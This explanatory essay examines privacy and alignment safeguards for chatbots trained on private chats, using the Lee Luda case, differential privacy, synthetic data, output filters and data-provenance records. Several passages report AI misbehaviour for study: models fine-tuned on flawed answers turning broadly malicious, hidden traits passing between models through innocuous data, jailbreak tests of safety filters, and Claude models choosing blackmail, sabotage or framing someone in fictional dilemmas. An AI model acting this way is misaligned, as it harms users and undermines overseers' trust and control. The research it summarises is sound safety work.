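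Until recently, someone had to read a whole chat to infer personal details from the clues in it. Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models can do this cheaply. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age and occupation. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Models could still infer such attributes after a standard anonymisation tool had removed identifying details.

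*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a person with some background knowledge could still learn from text that had been cleaned to protect privacy. A commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal details left 74% of the information unprotected in medical exam questions describing patients.

Two studies from 2026 went beyond guessing details, such as that someone is a nurse in Busan, and identified individuals. One of them, Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used interviews about people's work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer and published without names. Using ordinary AI models that could search the web, Li linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications, and in some cases to one person.

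Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the search across many people. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model reads everything a pseudonymous person has written and extracts clues to identity.
2. The system searches a second collection of profiles for the people who best match those clues.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and either picks one or declines to answer.

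At best, the system correctly matched 68% of people, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. For every 100 people, it would match about 76 and get about eight of those wrong. At the same reliability, the best older method matched almost nobody.

These people had left traces in public, but Tom may not have. Matching someone to a text requires a second source, so a private chat with few links to the writer's public life is safer than these results suggest. However, private chats contain more intimate clues, and former partners and colleagues could recognize the writer from them without a database.

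Language models can also remove clues about the writer from a message. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025), Staab and colleagues use one model to infer the writer's personal attributes and another to rewrite the text that reveals them, repeating until the inferences fail. Tom's message might become "Skip it, I'll say you're not well." The method protected people better than commercial tools and kept more of the meaning. But it protects only against inferences the first model can make, and a stronger model might infer more.

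### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains, so it doesn't depend on finding every identifying clue.

The definition compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

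Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

Suppose dataset D includes Tom's message, D′ is the same dataset without it, and S is the set of models that would complete "I'll tell Mum your" with "migraine's back". The formula limits how much his message can raise the probability that training produces one of these models. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

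With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If training without Tom's message would produce such a model 1% of the time, training with it can do so at most 7.4% of the time, plus δ. Similarly, if someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Tom's message was in the data, they can become at most about 88% sure that it was, however closely they examine the model, if we ignore δ. They can still learn quite a lot within that limit.

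Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. They calculate how each training example would change the model's parameters, and scale the change down if it exceeds a fixed limit. They then sum the changes from many examples, add random noise and update the model. The limit stops one unusual message from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect it still has.

In practice, even weak noise may help. When Carlini and colleagues added far too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, the exposure of their planted secrets still fell sharply. Results were less encouraging in the hospital study by Szep and colleagues, where differential privacy greatly reduced leaks in some settings but could also make training unstable.

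Differential privacy does not remove prejudice. If thousands of people make the same sneering remark, no single record has much effect on the model, so it can learn the remark while the privacy guarantee still holds. Differential privacy also can't replace consent, since the company still uses the messages. It would not have helped the first Luda's users, because that bot sent stored messages directly.

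### Ten messages and twenty phones

The value of ε means little without the unit it protects, which may be a message, a conversation or everything from one person. Suppose a developer protects each message at ε = 2, and Hana's address appears in ten messages. Removing the address from the data means changing ten records, and the limit multiplies with each one:

e² × e² × ... (ten times) = e^(10 × 2) = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million.

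The address therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 20. The corresponding limit, 485 million, is too high to offer any real reassurance, though the model won't necessarily reveal the address. To protect the address at ε = 2, the developer would have to protect each message at ε = 0.2, which takes much more noise.

The usual solution is to protect everything from one user as a single unit, the strictest in common use. The guarantee then covers Hana's address however often she repeats it. But it protects the person who uploads the messages better than the other people in the conversation. Tom's messages are on other people's phones. If he has told 20 friends about his divorce and all of them use the service, a guarantee of ε = 1 per user becomes ε = 20 for the divorce, which gives the same limit of 485 million.

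### Gboard and VaultGemma

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, comes closest to being a large product that learns from private messages under such a guarantee. Its language models suggest the next word as people type. They are trained by federated learning, in which a phone downloads the current model, calculates an update from what its owner has typed and sends back only the update. Google's servers combine updates from thousands of phones and add noise.

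Keeping the text on the phone is not enough by itself, because both the model updates the phone sends and the finished model can contain traces of the text. The privacy guarantee comes from noise added during training.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Google had deployed more than 20 language models with differential privacy guarantees and would require these guarantees for all new neural language models in Gboard. By early 2024 there were more than 30 such models, with ε values from 0.994 to 13.69. Each guarantee covers all the data from one device.

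With an epsilon of 0.994, one device's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, while at 13.69 the limit is about 880,000 times. Both models are differentially private, but only the first has a guarantee that would reassure many people. The second may be just as safe in practice, but only testing would show whether it is.

Google evidently considers Gboard's models good enough for its users. But suggesting the next word is much easier than holding a conversation, and these models are tiny compared with a chatbot's. Gboard also learns from millions of phones, so the noise matters less than it would for a start-up with 10,000 customers.

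In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave the model the beginnings of passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them word for word. They detected none.

The loss of quality in VaultGemma was considerable. Google rated it roughly level with GPT-2, a model from 2019. The scores below compare it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

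| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11% | 40% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39% | 62% |
| Easy school science | 52% | 73% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 68% | 74% |

VaultGemma's performance dropped most on trivia, which makes sense because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few texts much like a personal secret. A companion chatbot doesn't need much trivia, but VaultGemma also did much worse on the continuation test, which is closer to conversation.

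Google's protection also applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A couple's chat over several years would fill hundreds of sequences, and an address could appear in many of them. Google points out that the model can learn information that appears in many sequences. Developers want this for public web text, but it would be a serious gap for private messages.

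A chatbot company would probably start with a model already trained on public text. It could apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning the model on private messages, with the guarantee covering all of a user's messages together. The model would keep most of its general ability, and the guarantee would cover the most sensitive data.

### Synthetic conversations

A developer can also avoid private messages by having a language model write the training conversations. For *SODA* (2023), Kim, Hessel and colleagues started with simple facts about social life, such as how someone might feel after a friend's help. They had an OpenAI model expand each fact into a short story and then into a conversation, producing about 1.5 million conversations. Human judges found these more natural and consistent than conversations people had written for earlier datasets. Judges also rated a chatbot trained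 on the collection as more natural than several others, including one built by Roller and colleagues at Facebook.

This weakens the argument that a company needs couples' chats to make a bot sound natural. But the conversations were in English, and a Korean start-up in 2020 had no comparable model that could write them in Korean.

At Google, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to make public text more like phone messages and to write new messages (*Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*). They then trained keyboard models on the result. On millions of phones, these models predicted the next word people typed 19% and 23% more accurately, in relative terms, than a model first trained on ordinary public text. If that model guessed ten words in 100 correctly, the new ones would guess about 12.

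Synthetic text gave the models a better start, but Google still trained them on users' typing afterwards, with differential privacy. The researchers did not show that synthetic text could replace real messages entirely.

The protection also depends on the data used to train the model that writes the conversations. If Scatter Lab fine-tuned a model on couples' chats and had it write a million new ones, some of Tom's details might appear in them. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who sees only the synthetic text can use it to infer which records a model was fine-tuned on. If the developer trains the model with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers everything the model writes. The synthetic conversations can also repeat prejudice the model has learned, whether or not it was trained on private data.

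### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates takes the fewest resources of these measures, and it works well against the memorisation of repeated passages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues removed such passages from large collections of web text (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021). Models trained on the cleaned text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to be at least as accurate.

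Deduplication has a large effect because models reproduce repeated passages disproportionately often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

Removing duplicates helps less with private chats because people repeat details, such as an address, in differently worded messages. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Developers could instead search for repeated details and replace them, but they would face the same difficulty as with pseudonymisation.

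### Filters

A filter can check the user's message, the bot's reply or both. Unlike filtering the training data, it doesn't change the model, but a developer can add or update it within hours.

A filter can compare each reply with the training data and block any copied text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every word-for-word copy, but they could still extract memorised text by asking for it in a slightly different style. In a companion chatbot, the filter would also have to ignore short matches, because a phrase like "good night, sleep well" surely appears in thousands of chats. It would then miss leaked phone numbers, which are also short.

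Offensive language is harder to filter because users adapt. Song, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, studied about 6.25 million pairs of messages and replies from SimSimi, the chatbot that users teach directly. Existing filters often failed when users misspelled words on purpose. The researchers trained a detector on text with randomly hidden parts, so that it relied less on any one word. It outperformed existing models and handled altered spellings well.

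Recognising what users are trying to do is harder still. In the test that Choi and colleagues built from real Luda chats, GPT-4 was sensitive to attempts to extract private information. It scored 0.20 for hate speech and harassment on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It often misclassified attempts to draw the bot into hateful opinions as technical tests. Newer models would probably do better, but even the human labellers often disagreed. A company that penalises users for abuse, as Scatter Lab does, should therefore expect to punish some innocent people.

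Filters can work very well when the forbidden content is clearly defined. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters to block help with dangerous weapons, mainly chemical ones. They tested a model with and without the filters on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get round its restrictions. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only about 0.4 percentage points.

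A companion chatbot's failures are rarely easy to define. The reply "I really hate them, they look disgusting" is fine if the question was about centipedes but hateful if it was about lesbians. A filter therefore has to check the reply together with the question, and sometimes with the whole conversation. Modern language models can do this far better than Scatter Lab's keyword list could in 2020, but no public measurement shows how well the filters on Luda or Zeta do it.

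### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated replies in place of stored ones | Sending real messages to strangers | Follows from the design; no known leak from the new Luda, but no independent test | The model can still memorise details |
| Pseudonymisation | Exposure of names and numbers | Weak: one AI system matched up to 68% of pseudonymous writers | Context still identifies people |
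| Differential privacy | Memorisation of one record or one user's data | Strong: a mathematical limit, and no detected memorisation in VaultGemma | Loss of quality, repeated details, counterparts and prejudice |
| Training on the phone | Collection of messages on company servers | Google uses it for more than 30 Gboard models | Updates and finished models can leak without added noise |
| Synthetic conversations | Need for private messages | Good: 19% and 23% better word prediction than with ordinary public text | The writing model may pass on secrets or prejudice |
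| Removal of duplicates | Memorisation of repeated passages | Good: about a tenth as much memorised output | Reworded copies and repeated details |
| Output filters | Copied text and harmful replies | Mixed: successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% for weapons, but rewording defeats copy filters | Remarks that are harmful only in context |
| Detection of abusive users | Harassment and deliberate provocation | Weak: GPT-4 scored 0.20 out of 1 on hate speech and harassment | False accusations, and harm that nobody provoked |
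| Outside review | Unverified company claims | Promising: six of six services kept to safeguards agreed with the PIPC | No published inspection of the relaunched Luda |

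## Should the origin of training data be treated as an alignment safeguard?

Most of Scatter Lab's safeguards for the new Luda applied to messages it had already decided to use. A stricter rule would bar developers from training on any data until they had recorded and checked its provenance, meaning where it came from, on what terms they got it, who wrote it and what it contains. Privacy law already requires parts of this record. The more ambitious claim is that a model trained under this rule will also behave better. If so, provenance is an alignment safeguard, a measure meant to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

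### Permission and content

The rule combines a check on permission with a check on content. The permission check covers whether the people who wrote the messages agreed to this use, or whether the law allows it without their agreement. A lawyer can often work that out from consent screens and contracts without reading the chats. The content check covers what is in the chats, such as addresses, slurs or bad advice, so someone has to read them or run software over them.

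Getting permission to use training data can't directly improve a model's behaviour. Suppose two companies have identical archives of private messages. One got consent from everyone in the conversations, and the other stole its copy. If both run the same training program with the same random settings, they get the same model, because the program receives only the text.

Asking for consent might improve alignment indirectly. When people refuse, the developer has to leave out their messages, which changes the training data. A company that must explain to customers what it will do with their chats may also look at those chats more carefully. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, and leaving out messages could make alignment worse if considerate people refuse more often than others.

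Whether a reply counts as a failure also depends partly on permission. Suppose a company's bot sends a stranger the line "Skip it, I'll tell Mum your migraine's back." The bot does the same thing whether the company paid an actor to write the line or Tom wrote it to Hana, but only in the second case has the stranger read a private message. In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the two cases differ in the terms of sharing. Permission makes this difference for leaks but not for insults, since a slur hurts people no matter who agreed to its use.

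### Six thousand answers with insecure code

The best evidence that unsuspected content can change a model's behaviour comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

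Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with bad advice about health, law and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a reviewer who looks only for outrageous examples would miss the more harmful ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared with 25% bad answers in the health data, but the code data had to be 75% bad.

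Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its initial training, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a nasty character because such a character would be likely to give those answers, and the model then shows the character's other habits too. In this case, training on only 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the damage.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) highlights a comparison from the original experiment, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The purpose of a text can therefore matter as much as the text. But the researchers had put the purpose into the training examples, and a note in the developer's files would have had no such effect.

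It is unclear how far this applies to private messages, because language models wrote the data in these experiments. Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written data, including 6,000 insecure functions from real software. After they excluded models that had started to ramble, misalignment in the ordinary GPT-4o stayed below 1%. A version without safety training became more misaligned after training on human text, even harmless text, but mostly in ways it had shown before.

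Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for human text that might do the same damage. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment. Many of these were about villains and domination. They paired documents of this kind with suitable questions and fine-tuned three models on the pairs. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence.

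Vetter and colleagues can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine's phrasing makes the difference. Testing real private chats would help distinguish the two, because their short replies are somewhat like question-and-answer exchanges but were written by people. For now, emergent misalignment is a good reason to check synthetic conversations, but a weaker reason to fear Tom's messages.

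### Traits that no reader can find

In research on subliminal learning, the origin of data matters even when its content looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with malicious tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

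Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's preference for an animal can pass to a student model through ordinary sentences. The teacher, a GPT-4.1 nano model that preferred a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points compared with training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large when the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins. It varied a lot between animals, though, and was not statistically significant for owls.

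A person could read all of this text and find nothing wrong with it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where the data came from and testing the model that produced it may still work where reading the data fails. Their suggestion is the most direct support for treating data origin as an alignment safeguard, but it depends on knowing which model wrote a text and has nothing to do with consent.

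Unlike Hana's chat with Tom, her chat with a companion bot has a teacher model, because the bot wrote half of it. A company that trains the next version of its bot on the bot's replies may pass on a tendency that no filter can detect. The risk is greatest if both versions come from the same base model, since the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a chat. One student model, trained on numbers from a model that favored wolves, named wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them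 out. The untrained model named wolves 9% of the time.

*The Balloon Effect* (2026) makes the problem harder to dismiss. Its experiments measured how traits transfer to student models when all parameters are trained, and its full title describes traits that "always slip through the channel left open". A company shouldn't rely on its training method to block them. Recording which model wrote each message takes very little effort by comparison.

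### Removing dangerous knowledge from the start

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing knowledge related to biological weapons from a model's initial training data can keep the model from learning it. A simple filter flagged documents that contained at least two words from a blocklist, and a small language model could then judge the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

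The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the dangerous subjects and about as well on everything else. Further training can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the effects of filtering withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology.

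This is strong evidence for checking content, although the filter did not check who had written a document or agreed to its use. It is weaker evidence for companion chatbots, because casual prejudice often lacks the recognisable vocabulary of dangerous biology. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Similarly, a bot that never trained on a slur could pick it up from a user during a conversation.

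Most chatbot developers fine-tune someone else's model. They can thoroughly check the messages they add and still know little about the far larger amount of text the model was first trained on. To check that text, they would also need the supplier's records.

### Finding the cause and deleting the data

When a model misbehaves, the developer will want to know which training data caused it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) introduce a fast way to search for that data. They calculate how each training example would change some of the model's parameters, and compare that with the change an unsafe answer would produce. If the two changes point in the same direction, the example may have contributed to the misbehavior. They scored 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

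Removing the 20% of examples flagged as most suspicious, then training several models on the rest, reduced the success of an automated attack on the models' safety rules by up to 22%. This worked better than asking a language model to read and judge each example, because much of the removed data looked innocent, such as arithmetic word problems.

The method can't identify the cause with certainty. Reddy and colleagues tested it on two models trained on insecure code by comparing random pairs of secure and insecure examples. The insecure example scored higher in 60% of pairs for one model and 87% for the other, when chance would give 50%. Finding a suspicious example is also of limited use without records of where it came from. Suppose the scores point to a sneering remark about foreigners. With those records, the company can see that the remark came from a batch it bought in March, examine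 the rest of that batch and retrain without it.

Records also let a company honour deletion requests, since a company that has removed the names needs a key to find Hana's messages. But the key is sensitive, because it lists who uploaded conversations and whom they were talking to. The company would have to store the key separately, let few people use it and delete it when it's no longer needed.

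### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

The first argument against the claim is that permission is often a poor guide to whether content is harmful. South Korea's national language institute presumably had contributors' consent to compile their messenger conversations, yet Go and colleagues found hateful remarks in them. Conversely, a 13-year-old's chat about homework may be harmless, but a company that collects it without a parent's consent breaks Korean law. A developer who treats a valid consent form as evidence of good content may check the chats less carefully.

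In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also challenge the content check. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on cleaned web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to some of the training sets. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives the models' toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100.

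| Later correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With any of the corrections, the model trained on them was less toxic than the one trained without them. Li and colleagues think the posts gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also harmed general language ability, especially in the model trained on 4chan posts.

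The result counts against automatically removing everything offensive. It counts much less against keeping records of where data came from, because the researchers knew exactly how much 4chan text each model had received. Keeping offensive text also wouldn't have helped the first Luda, because a hateful sentence in a response database doesn't teach the bot to recognise hatred, and the bot can send that sentence as a reply when a user's message matches it.

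Li and colleagues also tested an older method that includes a record in the training text itself. The developer labels each passage as toxic or non-toxic before training, and later asks the model for a non-toxic passage. On the test in the table, this cut the score for clean text from 41.4 to 19.0, but it made almost no difference on a second test.

### Good examples with bad results

A more serious problem for the claim is that a developer can approve every example and still get a model that behaves badly. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was the right thing to do, for instance so that other scientists could repeat a study. They then asked the models about situations where people's privacy was at stake, such as what a mobile app should do with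 its users' data. The share of seriously wrong answers rose from at most 2.4% before the training to between 12% and 31% afterwards.

The researchers found that adding up to four times as much general safety data didn't reliably help, but adding data about the specific situation did. They conclude that developers can hardly predict a model's behaviour from its training data alone and have to test the finished model.

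The origin of training data probably matters more for private messages than for the insecure code that researchers have studied. Partners ask each other for photos, want to know where the other person is and sulk when they get no answer, and nothing is wrong with those messages between two adults who chose each other. A bot that picked up the same habits and used them on a 13-year-old would be alarming, even though no reviewer would have found a bad message in the data. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with real chats, so the comparison with insecure code is only an analogy.

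Anthropic's work on its own models suggests that training a model on examples of good behaviour can improve it less than one would expect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude models into fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. One model did so 22% of the time. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%.

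They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%. The assistant had acted properly in both sets, but in the second it usually explained why. A much smaller set, in which Claude advised users about the users' own dilemmas, worked just as well and carried over better to other tests.

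Anthropic made both sets of transcripts with its own model, so permission was not an issue, and a filter for bad behaviour would have passed both. A record of how Anthropic made them would have shown the difference, because it would have included the instructions that the researchers later removed. A useful record of synthetic data therefore has to cover both who made the data and how.

The effect of a batch also depends on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models went through identical fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had previously trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a new base model on the same approved chats therefore has to test the result again.

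### Lee Luda, Tay and Replika compared

The table sorts three chatbots from earlier in the story by permission, content and behaviour.

| Chatbot | Permission | Content | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Luda (2020–21) | Invalid, according to the regulator and a court | Names and contact details, almost certainly some prejudice | Leaks, hateful remarks and sexual replies |
| Tay (2016) | No known ruling; public data, comedians' material and users' posts | Racist phrases that users taught it | Racist and antisemitic posts |
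| Replika (complaints from 2017 to 2023) | Italy fined the company for not identifying its legal grounds, but has not ruled on training | Web text, scripts, and users' messages and ratings | Unwanted sexual advances |

The table cannot show how much the records matter, because all three chatbots in it are well known for behaving badly. Each also had some problem with its data, which seems to support the claim, but there are no chatbots that behaved well to compare them with. A chatbot that never offended anyone would not be in the news, whether its training messages were carelessly collected or carefully documented.

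Tay is only one case, but it reveals a gap in the rule. A check before launch wouldn't have been enough, because most of what ruined Tay arrived afterwards, while it was still learning. The apparent success of the relaunched Luda can't confidently be credited to provenance, because Scatter Lab changed the consent, the content checks and the whole design at once. Any of these changes could explain why no leaks have come to light.

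A company with a properly consented archive could settle part of the question with an experiment. It would split the archive at random, check the content of one half, and train an otherwise identical bot on each half. Judges who didn't know which bot was which would then count the leaks and slurs. Testing the effect of permission this way would be harder, because the company would have to train a bot on the messages of people who had refused.

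### A check for one batch of messages

After the Luda decision, South Korea's regulator promised AI developers on-site advice and a checklist for protecting personal information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A check also meant to improve a chatbot's behaviour would have to cover more than personal information. The entries below are for an invented batch of data from a relationship app like Science of Love.

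| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 310 conversations that customers uploaded in March |
| Terms | Every uploader agreed separately to chatbot training. The company asked all 310 counterparts, and 120 agreed. It kept only those 120 conversations, with 15,000 messages |
| Authors | 240 adults; no messages written by a bot |
| Contents | Reviewers read 3,000 random messages and found 9 names the filter had missed, 41 mentions of health and 2 slurs |
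| Changes | Software replaced names and numbers; the conversations remain whole |
| Use | Fine-tuning a generative chatbot; never a response database |
| Decision | Rejected until the filter improves |
| Later entries | Models trained on the batch, results of their tests, deletion requests |

At nine missed names in 3,000 messages, the whole batch probably contains about 45, which is a good reason to send it back. Because some messages mention health, the company needs explicit consent for that kind of data in Europe. Reviewers should judge the slurs by whom they target and whether the speaker was quoting someone, and the company might keep a few as labelled examples of what to avoid.

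The sample size determines how rare a problem reviewers can expect to find. If a problem occurs in a fraction p of messages, the chance of missing it in a random sample of n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance below 5%, reviewers need to read about 3/p messages. For a problem that occurs once in 1,000 messages, that means reading 3,000, which takes about four hours at five seconds each. For one that occurs once in 100,000, it means reading 300,000, which takes more than 400 hours, so software has to read most of them.

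The "decision" entry makes the record a safeguard. Someone must be able to refuse a batch of data, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. Without that power, the company could accurately document harmful data and still train on it.

### Datasheets and the EU's training summary

Researchers have long recommended documenting datasets in writing. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, whether people consented and what others should use it for. The answers cover much of what a batch check needs. But a datasheet usually describes a finished dataset for others who may use it, and nobody gains the power to stop a training run by filling one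 out.

The closest legal equivalent to such a safeguard is Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Developers that took data from the internet must list the websites that supplied the most.

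WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the template as a way to help enforce copyright and data protection law, which concern permission to use data. A summary based on the template may help a publisher discover that a company copied its site, but a list of websites wouldn't have included the chats that customers uploaded to Science of Love. Even if a company disclosed that it had used customers' conversations, Tom couldn't tell whether his were among them.

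| | Batch check | Datasheet | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | One batch | One dataset | All the training content of one model |
| Main reader | The person who approves the training | Other developers and researchers | The public |
| Can stop training | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Helps find one person's messages | Yes, with a separate key | Rarely | No |

A company can't fill these gaps by publishing its batch records, because the records contain details about the people in the chats. But an auditor could read them in confidence and compare them with the public summary. If the summary mentions only websites and licensed books, but the records list 120 couples' conversations, the auditor has found a problem before anyone talks to the bot.
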